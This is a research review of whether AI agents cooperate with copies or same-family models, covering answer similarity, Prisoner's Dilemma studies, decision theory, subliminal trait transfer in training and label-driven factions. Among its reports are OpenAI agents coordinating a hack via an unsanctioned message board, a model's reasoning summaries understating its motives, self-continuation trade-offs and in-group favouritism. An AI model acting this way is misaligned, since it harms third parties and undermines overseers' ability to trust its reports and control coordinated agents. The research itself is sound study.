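Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for slogans or metaphors, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They compared the answers' embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

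These figures have the same weakness as raw agreement. Two answers to a request for an iPhone case description will resemble each other simply because both describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that these pairs aren't a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so the baseline accounts for a good part of their similarity but not all of it.

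The researchers also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river, so two answers drawn at random would both mention a river in about 65 percent of cases. But time was one of the least varied of 12 topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

Neither study collected answers from people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did, which found that language models' creative answers were much more similar to each other than people's were. Ballestero and colleagues also found that even different models named the same item more often than two people did. It is therefore likely that different models do give similar answers, though the similarity is probably smaller than the original figures suggest.

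### Competing alike, cooperating differently

Competent models have a reason to agree on exam answers, but not on what to do in a social dilemma. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The models behaved similarly in coordination games and in games that reward anticipating what others will do. In cooperation games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

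These average rates give how often two agents would match if they chose independently, but they don't measure whether the agents' choices are correlated. Two independent agents with GPT-5 Nano's rate would match 97 percent of the time, and two with Opus 4.6's rate would match 59 percent. One of each would match only 29 percent of the time.

Each model's reaction to the previous round is more informative. If the other player had just cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 percent. After a defection, both almost always defected. The two models would therefore behave very differently with a cooperative partner but almost identically with a hostile one. Opus 4.6 played only against scripted strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models, but that can hardly explain such a large gap after the same move.

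A model's developer predicted how much it cooperated better than its size or reasoning ability did. Even so, models from one developer often differed widely:

- Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time, and its smaller Haiku models about 40 percent.
- Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.
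- Google's Flash models went the other way, from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3.

Affonso also compared the wording of the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's models used similar wording to each other, but among the remaining models, those from the same developer were no more alike than those from different developers. The evidence is most limited for the most advanced models, which played each combination of game and opponent only once.

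Even the differences between developers depend on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the cooperative Anthropic models here, but it almost always defected in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues. In those games, it was told to maximize its own points, and there were no later rounds in which cooperating could benefit it.

Models can also react to the same change in opposite ways. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) plotted how five models' cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs. The curves were negatively correlated for six of the ten model pairs. The prompt language that produced the most cooperation also differed from model to model. This conflicts with *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which reports that language had similar effects across models, with Arabic prompts producing the most unconditional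 defection.

Explicit instructions seem to have more uniform effects. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) told models to play economic games with traits such as altruism at levels from 1 to 5, and measured how strongly each trait changed a model's choices in each game. The effects in four newer models, including ones from Anthropic and DeepSeek, correlated with those in GPT-4.1 at 0.83 to 0.88. Two models can therefore respond to an instruction to be generous in much the same way and still differ in how generous they are without it. A similarity score computed from exam answers could easily miss that difference.

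*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) finds that pairs of models with similar internal encodings cooperate more, and that similarity in their choices doesn't explain the increase.

### When different people write the prompts

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the prompts, whereas agents in real markets would often get theirs from different people.

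Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, tested this with negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buying agent and another for a selling agent. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between benefited both. Participants earned a bonus for better deals and could test their prompts before submitting them. Other participants negotiated in person, without agents.

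*Agentic Interactions* reports that outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation in the agents' results, and numerical encodings of the prompts explained 63 percent. The researchers also matched each person's agent with different opponents. According to the paper, who designed an agent mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more.

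In a financial trading experiment, by contrast, language-model traders varied less in strategy than human ones and mostly kept prices close to the asset's real value (*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, 2025). The most likely reason for the difference is that many people wrote the instructions for the car negotiations. Ballestero and colleagues likewise found that giving copies of a model different personas made them agree less.

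The varied prices show that sharing a model doesn't by itself make bargaining outcomes uniform. They are also a reason to doubt that an agent can predict its opponent's choices just by knowing which model the opponent runs on. But the agents' policies could still be related, since two copies with different instructions could respond in the same way to a low offer or a threat to walk away.

### What a shared base model does in training

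Experiments on subliminal learning provide more direct evidence about base models, though they concern training rather than play. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues concluded that with number sequences this works only if the teacher and student have the same base model.

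In their explanation, the teacher's preference slightly changes all its outputs, including the numbers. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, learning to imitate those numbers can shift its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, giving it the preference too. The same shift would have a less predictable effect on a model with different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account, finding that the signal depends partly on features specific to each model.

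Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of having the same base model matter. They used small models that differed in their random starting weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. A student counted as a success if it ended up more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every student in a control group. The last column shows the typical increase in that probability among successful students:

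| Teacher and student (Pythia models, except the last row) | Successful students | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model isn't necessary for the effect, but it makes the effect much stronger when the student learns from the teacher's finished sequences. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead, Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sharing a model.

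Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how a model's weights can change. They found no effect when they trained all the weights, and none at all in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained with its standard prompt mentioned wolves in 50 percent of replies with that prompt and 13 percent without it.

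Feng and colleagues argue that poorly chosen training settings explain part of this result. With better settings, the effect grew steadily stronger as they restricted training more. A student named cats as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time under the tightest restriction and 3 percent of the time when all its weights could change. But Tang and colleagues got the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

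Two copies that negotiate with each other don't normally retrain on each other's messages, so subliminal learning wouldn't make them choose alike during a game. It could matter over time, because developers often train models on text written by other models. Agents with a common base could then pick up each other's habits from data that looks harmless. The follow-up experiments mostly involved favorite animals, and it is unclear whether a tendency to cooperate would spread as easily.

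### Copies, families and different families

The evidence of correlation is strongest for copies with the same prompt. They make many of the same mistakes and agree more than different models do when naming things. Their correlation is harder to measure in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because models that nearly always defect show little variation. Even copies may behave quite differently when they have instructions from different people.

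Sharing a model family is a much weaker guide to whether two agents will choose alike than sharing the exact model. It modestly increases how often they make the same mistakes, and two generations from one developer can differ more in how much they cooperate than models from rival companies do. An agent that wants to know whether its opponent will act as it does should ask about the exact version and the prompt, not only the family.

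Models from different families also share many mistakes, and more accurate models seem to share more. There is no comparable evidence that they share a willingness to cooperate. An agent facing a leading model from another developer can probably predict that model's wrong answers on an exam better than its choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

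## Whether agents cooperate more when told they face a copy or a similar agent

An agent can take into account that it faces a copy of itself only if it knows this. In most experiments, researchers tell the agent in the prompt, sometimes falsely. The agent must then believe the prompt and use it to predict what the other agent will do. A model may therefore defect against its copy because it didn't realize it was facing one, or because it did but saw no reason to cooperate.

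In games where the players' interests coincide, telling models they faced an identical copy changed their rate of agreement by only about 2 percentage points. The effect can be much larger in social dilemmas, but it varies by model and sometimes depends on a few words in the prompt.

### Models that think they are playing themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players get 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it evenly, so each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player. The contributor therefore loses 0.2 points, while the pair gains 0.6.

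Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In one condition, they told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In the other, they falsely gave the model's own name as its opponent's. They also told each model to put collective welfare first or its own payoff first, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions in each condition.

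Telling a model by name that it was playing itself changed average contributions by as much as 4 points out of 10, but the direction depended on the instructions. Pairs instructed to serve the common good contributed less, and pairs instructed to be selfish contributed more. Long and Teplica guess that the cooperative models became wary of being exploited.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. They also stopped reminding the models of the rules and the opponent's name every round, and stopped asking for reasoning before each contribution. The table shows how much more each model contributed when the prompt gave its own name:

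| | Both collective, original | Both collective, reworded | Both selfish, original | Both selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

Across all nine combinations of instructions, the average size of the effect fell from about 1.8 points to 0.4. Long and Teplica say the effects carried over from one version to the other, but several switched sign. Sonnet 4 with selfish instructions, playing GPT-4o with collective ones, had given 3.9 points more when told it was playing itself. With the new prompts, it gave 0.3 points less. Because the researchers changed several things together, it isn't clear which one mattered. The reminders are a plausible cause. Sonnet 4 sometimes treated them as a hint to change its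 strategy, and in one game it mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder".

In a third study, four real copies of one model played together, so the two conditions differed only in what the prompt said. Under the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more and Llama up to 1.5 points more when told they were playing themselves, whereas with the original prompts they had given less. Qwen3 also gave up to 2.5 points more under the selfish instruction. GPT-4o's behavior didn't change significantly, and only 7 of the study's 12 comparisons were significant.

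It is also unclear whether the models understood that they were playing a copy. The prompts named the opponent, so a model had to recognize the name as its own. In one reply, Sonnet 4 read that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and concluded only that its opponent was another AI rather than a human. The models rarely mentioned playing themselves. No condition named a different model, so any specific name might have had a similar effect. The study is good evidence that small changes to the description of an opponent can change how models play, but weak evidence about how they treat a copy they recognize.

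### A similarity score from 0 to 100 percent

Kundu and colleagues avoided the problem of self-recognition by telling models how similar the other player was. Nine models played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. The prompt gave the similarity between the other agent's decision-making and the model's own as a percentage, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The researchers also told the models that both agents could see this percentage and that each was trying to maximize its own points. They collected ten replies at each level, and each reply gave a probability of cooperating.

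When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. (Models aren't always this uncooperative. In the repeated games that Affonso ran, some cooperated in most rounds.) Adding a score produced four patterns:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.
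- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100 percent.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score rose, up to 70 percent of the time at a score of 80, and then stopped cooperating altogether at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every level and became only slightly more cooperative as the score rose.

The six models in the first group switched near the threshold given by the evidential calculation, which is 50 or 75 percent depending on how the similarity score is interpreted.

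Haiku's written reasoning suggests why its cooperation collapsed. At 80 percent, it sometimes calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff. At 100 percent, it typically argued that defecting was the dominant choice, that an identical reasoner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Haiku chose its own answer first, then used the similarity to predict the other player's. An evidential reasoner would predict the other player's answer for each of its own possible actions before choosing one.

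Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Mentioning similarity may be enough to get these models to cooperate some of the time.

### Payoffs, wording and a third player

If models calculate expected payoffs, they should cooperate at lower scores when cooperation is worth more, and most of those tested did. Kundu and colleagues reran the experiment with five of the models and raised the payoff from the other player's cooperation, so that mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points instead of 2. With these higher payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 percent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference.

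In another test, a ranking of the four outcomes replaced the payoffs. A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so it gives no threshold. The models instead made up payoffs, usually the standard ones, and calculated as before.

Gemini followed the calculation more closely when it reasoned more. At the highest reasoning setting, it switched sharply from defecting to cooperating at about 50 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that longer reasoning leads a model to defect against a copy, although the researchers varied reasoning effort for only one model.

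Some models responded differently to the same similarity score depending on how it was worded. A calculating agent should treat "70 percent similar" and "30 percent different" alike, and Gemini did. But when the prompt described the score as a difference, Haiku defected at every level, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. A platform could therefore change how some agents behave by rephrasing its similarity reports.

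Cooperation also fell in the three-player Public Goods game. Gemini still cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60 percent or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time, even at 100 percent similarity, and Haiku stopped cooperating entirely.

The models were more reluctant to contribute than the theory predicts. Contributing costs 1 point and returns half a point, and each of the other two players adds another half point if it follows. The expected gain is *b* − 0.5, where *b* is the chance that each one follows, so the threshold is still 50 percent. The paper's own formula gives the same threshold. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models were put off by needing two others to join, since two players who are each 50 percent similar to the agent will both follow it only 25 percent of the time. That shouldn't matter, because the expected gain depends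 only on each player's chance of following, but the models may also have wrongly assumed that everyone had to join.

Models used the similarity score in some odd ways in games that aren't social dilemmas. In Stag Hunt, where models usually hunt the stag, a low score made them more cautious. In Chicken, each driver can go straight or give way, and the worst outcome is for both to go straight. Most models gave way about 90 percent of the time without a score and almost always with one. But at 0 percent similarity, Gemma always went straight, reasoning that a completely different player would do the opposite and give way. A score of zero could equally mean that the two choices are unrelated, in which case going straight is very risky.

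### The reasons models give

A high score might also increase cooperation by making a model more generous. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every score, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's, that similar players will reach the same answer, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 percent of replies.

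Most of these models seem to cooperate because they predict that it will bring a higher payoff, but they give different reasons why the other player's choice should depend on theirs. GPT-5.4 mini usually treated the opponent as a separate decision-maker and compared the two actions as a causal decision theorist would. Other models usually relied on the "following" reading of the score, in which an opponent that doesn't follow the agent defects.

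Small differences in reasoning could lead two copies of Kimi with the same prompt and the same score to make opposite choices. At a score of 50 percent, cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff on that reading. Kimi noted this tie in two replies. It cooperated in one because that kept mutual cooperation possible, and defected in the other because defecting has the better worst case.

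### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it measures something relevant to the decision. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models take this into account by telling them that the score came from one of ten tests, describing the test and asking them to think hard about how relevant it was. The tests ranged from decision-theory puzzles to a questionnaire about everyday interests, with items such as how much one would like to drive a bus.

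The choice of test made little difference. The most extreme tests used random numbers. Agents read in the prompt that an external process had tossed a coin or rolled a die for each of them, and that the score showed how often the two sequences matched. Such a score gives no information about either agent, but Gemini and Haiku still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, though when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

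Naming a test as the source of the similarity score also had an unexpected effect on Haiku. It stopped cooperating at the highest scores when the prompt gave no source, but cooperated at high rates from about 60 percent upwards when the prompt named a test, even an irrelevant one.

People can be swayed by irrelevant similarities too. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday.

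### Cooperation with measured scores

So far the researchers had chosen the similarity scores themselves. They next measured how similar five models were on four sets of questions, and gave each pair its measured score before a Prisoner's Dilemma. They computed the external scores by counting how often two models gave the same answer. They also asked each model to judge its similarity to another model from the other model's answers, explanations or both. The judging model couldn't see its own answers.

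The table shows the average payoffs, on a scale where 1 is universal defection and 2 is universal cooperation:

| Questions used for the score | Agreement rate | Judged from both | Judged from answers | Judged from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision-theory problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| **Personality** | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| **Moral choices** | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
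| **Very hard academic questions** | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

Cooperation ranged from almost none to a great deal, depending on the questions used to measure agreement. On the hard academic questions, the models often gave different answers, so their agreement scores were low and they defected. On personality questions and moral choices, they agreed often and mostly cooperated. Agreement about moral dilemmas led to more cooperation than agreement about decision theory because the scores were higher, though it's hard to see why it should be much better evidence about behavior in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

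The models usually rated each other as highly similar, even on the academic questions where they had given different answers. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged. Reading another model's explanations raised the ratings, perhaps because language models tend to find each other's reasoning familiar. This tendency to see similarity is a weakness if the other model then behaves differently.

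The average payoffs don't show that problem. In this game, the average payoff is 1 plus the fraction of choices that are cooperative, so a payoff of 1.73 means that models cooperated 73 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 mini had defected at every score. If it kept doing so, the five models could average at most 1.80, with the other four always cooperating. The best result in the table is also 1.80. In that case, GPT-5.4 mini would have scored 3 against each of the other models, and they would have scored 0 against it, after judging it to be similar to themselves.

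Kundu and colleagues rank scores based on moral choices and personality just above mediation as a way of getting models to cooperate. That ranking seems too high, because they apparently compare results from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with averages from four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts all produced higher average payoffs than any of the agreement rates did, though with a somewhat different set of models.

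### Identity or predictability

Telling a model that it is playing a copy of itself implies both that the opponent has the same identity and that the opponent will probably make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated these two factors in experiments on seven leading models. Some prompts stated whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as the model. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

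This suggests that predictability affects models' choices in these games and that being a copy matters only as evidence of it. If so, agents built on rival models could cooperate as well as copies, provided they had good reason to expect the same choice from each other. Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be rational pushed some of them in opposite directions, so agents given that instruction wouldn't necessarily make the same choice. Testing another agent may predict its choices better than asking what model it is. With only 5 to 10 test scenarios per model, the researchers could explain about half of the variation in how models behaved in new scenarios.

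Identity does seem to matter in some other settings. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy where each agent must earn credits to stay running. The model chose how many credits it and another agent would receive. In the basic version, the other agent made no choice and would never learn of the model's decision, so it could not match or repay a generous choice.

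Some prompts described the other agent as the model's own "continuation", and others described it as a "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both gave the agent an exact copy of the model's conversation up to that point. GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for either one as highly as credits for itself. However, it was often willing to be shut down so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a fork. Since the two were equally similar to the model, a calculation about correlated choices can't explain this difference.

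Perrault and Wilder then tried to encourage this calculation by telling the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and measure success by the average number of credits a model obtained. A model that reasons about its copies should see that it will do well if they all help each other. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 instead became less generous and mostly took what they could get immediately. Only Fable 5.1, which had been generous to nearly everyone in the basic version, began to favor its continuations and forks over other agents.

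GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous when the prompt said that decisions would be public, but the summaries of its reasoning often understated the role of reputation. This is a reason to be cautious about the justifications that models gave in Kundu and colleagues' experiments too, although those models' responses to changed payoffs support what they wrote.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the model's payoff depends on what the other agent does, so it helps to be able to predict that agent. When a model divides credits, the other agent's choices don't matter, and how closely related the prompt says the two are may matter more. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models lack firm dispositions in this area and that reframing the situation can change their behavior dramatically. The environment was also obviously artificial, and GLM 5.3 referred to a test or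 simulation in 19 percent of its replies even in the basic version.

### Working out similarity from play

Agents in real markets are unlikely to be told reliably how similar they are, but they might be able to infer it. In the 2026 experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, language-model agents had to infer their similarity from records of past games played either against each other or against the same scripted characters.

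In simple social dilemmas where classical game theory predicts defection, the agents settled into stable cooperation when they planned ahead. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their theory of embedded agents, which treat their own deliberation as evidence about what similar partners will decide.

The records of games against scripted characters test this explanation better than records of games the two agents played against each other. Agents that have already played each other may cooperate because each has learned to reward the other's cooperation, even if they are not similar. Agents that have only played the same scripted characters have no such history, so they are more likely to be using the records to judge how similar they are.

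The result also bears on the tickle defense, the argument that an agent which already knows its own inclinations learns nothing about its copy by choosing. An agent that uses a record to compare itself with another also sees its own past behavior. In theory this could remove its reason to cooperate, but cooperation was stable. Perhaps the records left the agents uncertain enough about their next choice, or perhaps the agents didn't reason this way.

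A full record gives an agent more information than a score does. Kundu and colleagues showed their models only a number to keep them from forming a detailed picture of the opponent. An agent with a full record could notice, for example, that its opponent resembles it with cooperative partners but not with hostile ones. It could also predict the opponent's next move without considering similarity, which makes it harder to tell why any cooperation occurred.

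### What models say about decision theory

One might expect models that cooperate with a copy because of evidential reasoning to endorse that reasoning when asked. To test this, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues wrote questions based on Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. Some have correct answers and test whether a model can work through such a puzzle, while others ask for its attitude. One attitude question describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies, where one chooses first but the other doesn't see the choice.

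More capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favorably. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld's group established this trend, and Anthropic found it again in its 2026 evaluations for the Claude Opus 4.7 system card. If the trend continues and models act on these views, copies of future models should be more willing to cooperate with each other than copies of current models are.

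Leading models often name a different theory when asked directly which one is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Like evidential decision theory, it recommends cooperating with an exact copy in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

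But the decision theory a model says it supports doesn't reliably predict its behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol always supported functional decision theory, yet it became less generous to its own copies when Perrault and Wilder gave it a reason to coordinate with them. The models may have learned which theory is popular in discussions of these puzzles without learning to apply it.

Training can change what a model says and what it does. The LessWrong post describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. The researchers told the model that the other player had the same weights and was reading the same text. Each payoff was 1 point lower than in the usual table. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 replies, graded each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

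This method favors defection even though everyone is playing a copy. Suppose that 8 of the 16 replies cooperate. Each cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages about −0.07 points. Each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, and averages about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more common, and defectors keep their advantage as long as any reply still cooperates. Once all 16 defect, each gets 0 points instead of the 1 it would get if all cooperated.

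Before training, Kimi often reasoned its way to cooperation. In one long reply it called defection the dominant strategy, then decided that it was effectively choosing for both players, and cooperated. The training ran for 70 steps, until Kimi's behavior had stopped changing. Its opinions had changed as well:

- It was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct.
- On the 130 attitude questions from Oesterheld's set, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way.
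- When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it said yes in 18 of 20 replies, compared with none before.

The experiment shows how a model could lose its willingness to cooperate with copies without anyone intending it. Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on exactly this game, and according to the post, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker in more varied multi-agent training. It may also be easy to counteract by training the model on the attitudes its developer wants. But commercial training could involve far more than 70 steps of this kind of practice.

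## Whether kinship or labels drive favoritism between model families

Agents might favor their own model family because models built alike understand each other better, or because a prompt tells them who belongs to which group. These explanations predict different behavior when the labels are false or missing. If kinship matters, agents should favor their own family even when nobody has told them who belongs to it. If labels matter, agents should follow them even when they are false, and should show no favoritism when there are none.

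The question first came up with language models that grade other models' answers. These judges often give their own writing higher marks than comparable answers. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes two explanations from earlier research on this bias. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked it to models' ability to recognize their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2025) argued that judges prefer any text they find predictable, which would include their own.

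Besides grading text, agents in a group choose whom to contact, whom to support and whose answers to adopt. They sometimes organize themselves without anyone planning it. The AI evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

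### Groups that split along their labels

Del Giudice and colleagues had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents make joint decisions. The agents ran on open models from three, four or five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. They played two games:

- **Leader Election.** Every agent votes for a leader in each round. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.
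- **Exclusion.** Every agent votes to remove another agent, who leaves if about two-thirds of the votes agree. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a set size in time.

In each round, every agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The group succeeds or fails as a whole, and no agent is rewarded for supporting a related one.

The researchers varied what the prompts said about the agents' identities. Some groups saw only numbered names, such as "agent_3". Others saw every agent's true model family, including their own. In a third version, they shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one. They also replaced the family names with colors, such as teal and coral, and shuffled those too. They ran each combination 50 times.

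They looked for factions in four steps:

1. For each pair of agents, they calculated how often the one who received a message voted in the next round as the sender had just voted.
2. They divided the average rate for pairs with the same label by the average for pairs with different labels. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Pairs that never made contact counted as zero, so the ratio reflects whom agents contacted as well as whom they followed.
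3. A standard algorithm that did not know the labels sorted the agents into clusters that often agreed.
4. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

They called a group factional only if both the ratio and the match passed statistical tests. The table shows the range of match scores across group sizes:

| | Leader Election | Exclusion |
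|---|---|---|
| **No labels: match with true families** | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| **True labels** | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| **Shuffled labels: match with labels** | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| **Shuffled labels: match with true families** | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

All 24 experiments with family names produced factions, and none of the 12 without them did. When the names were false, the factions followed the false names. In two of these experiments, the factions also matched the true families well enough to pass the tests. Both had nine agents split 4, 3 and 2 between families. With that split, giving every agent a false name meant giving all members of one family the same name, so some overlap with the true families was unavoidable.

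The families' reputations can't explain this result, because colors also produced factions every time. In Exclusion, the color factions were usually even clearer than the family ones, with a match of up to 0.95. The findings also held without Gemma in the groups.

Del Giudice and colleagues found that models predicted other agents' messages slightly better when the messages came from their own family, whatever labels the agents saw. But when the researchers measured how much probability an agent gave to copying another's vote, its preference followed the announced label.

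The agents would have had trouble recognizing other models from their own family, because they often failed to identify which family they belonged to. When asked, they named the right one in only 35 percent of answers. After reading a false label, they repeated it 78 percent of the time.

Some of the clustering may be an attempt to coordinate, because the games gave agents some reason to form alliances. According to the Leader Election prompt, the leader will speak to humans for the group and pass on their orders, so an agent might want a leader who seems to be on its side. One agent that ran on Qwen but was labeled GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen leader "weakens our collective influence". In Exclusion, agents can also use the labels to agree on whom to remove.

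### What the labels cost

True labels made it harder for groups to decide, which suggests that labels were not mainly a way to coordinate. Groups with true labels took about 30 percent more rounds on average and generated 55 percent more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Their average success rate was 81 percent, compared with 96 percent without labels. Those two success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was too hard for almost every group, with 8 of 100 succeeding without labels and none with them.

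The damage varied widely. Success fell only from 100 to 96 percent in Leader Election with nine agents, but from 82.5 to 50 percent in Exclusion with 12 agents.

Del Giudice and colleagues then gave the groups difficult science questions, with the elected leader's answer counting as the group's. Labels again produced factions and lowered the share of correct group answers, from 82 to 75 percent with nine agents and from 72 to 64 percent with 12. In one game, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It adopted the wrong answer after hearing it from two Qwen agents, and the group then elected the agent it had voted for.

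The researchers recommend hiding the labels from the agents. The software that routes messages can still keep a record of which model is which. They tested only open models of modest size, so it is unclear whether labels would do as much damage among the strongest commercial models.

### Whose wrong answers a model accepts

In a group, labels affect both whom agents contact and what they hear. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) avoided this complication by testing one model at a time. The model saw a question with a single correct answer, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers measured conformity, the share of trials in which the model dropped the answer it had given alone and adopted the majority's.

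They tested 12 open models on tasks ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to science and logic questions. Without labels, conformity averaged 13.3 percent. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and labeled each of the other participants:

| Groups in the prompt | Wrong majority from the model's group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| **Model families** | 16.4% | 6.9% |
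| **Blue and green** | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| **AI and human** | 17.4% | 11.8% |

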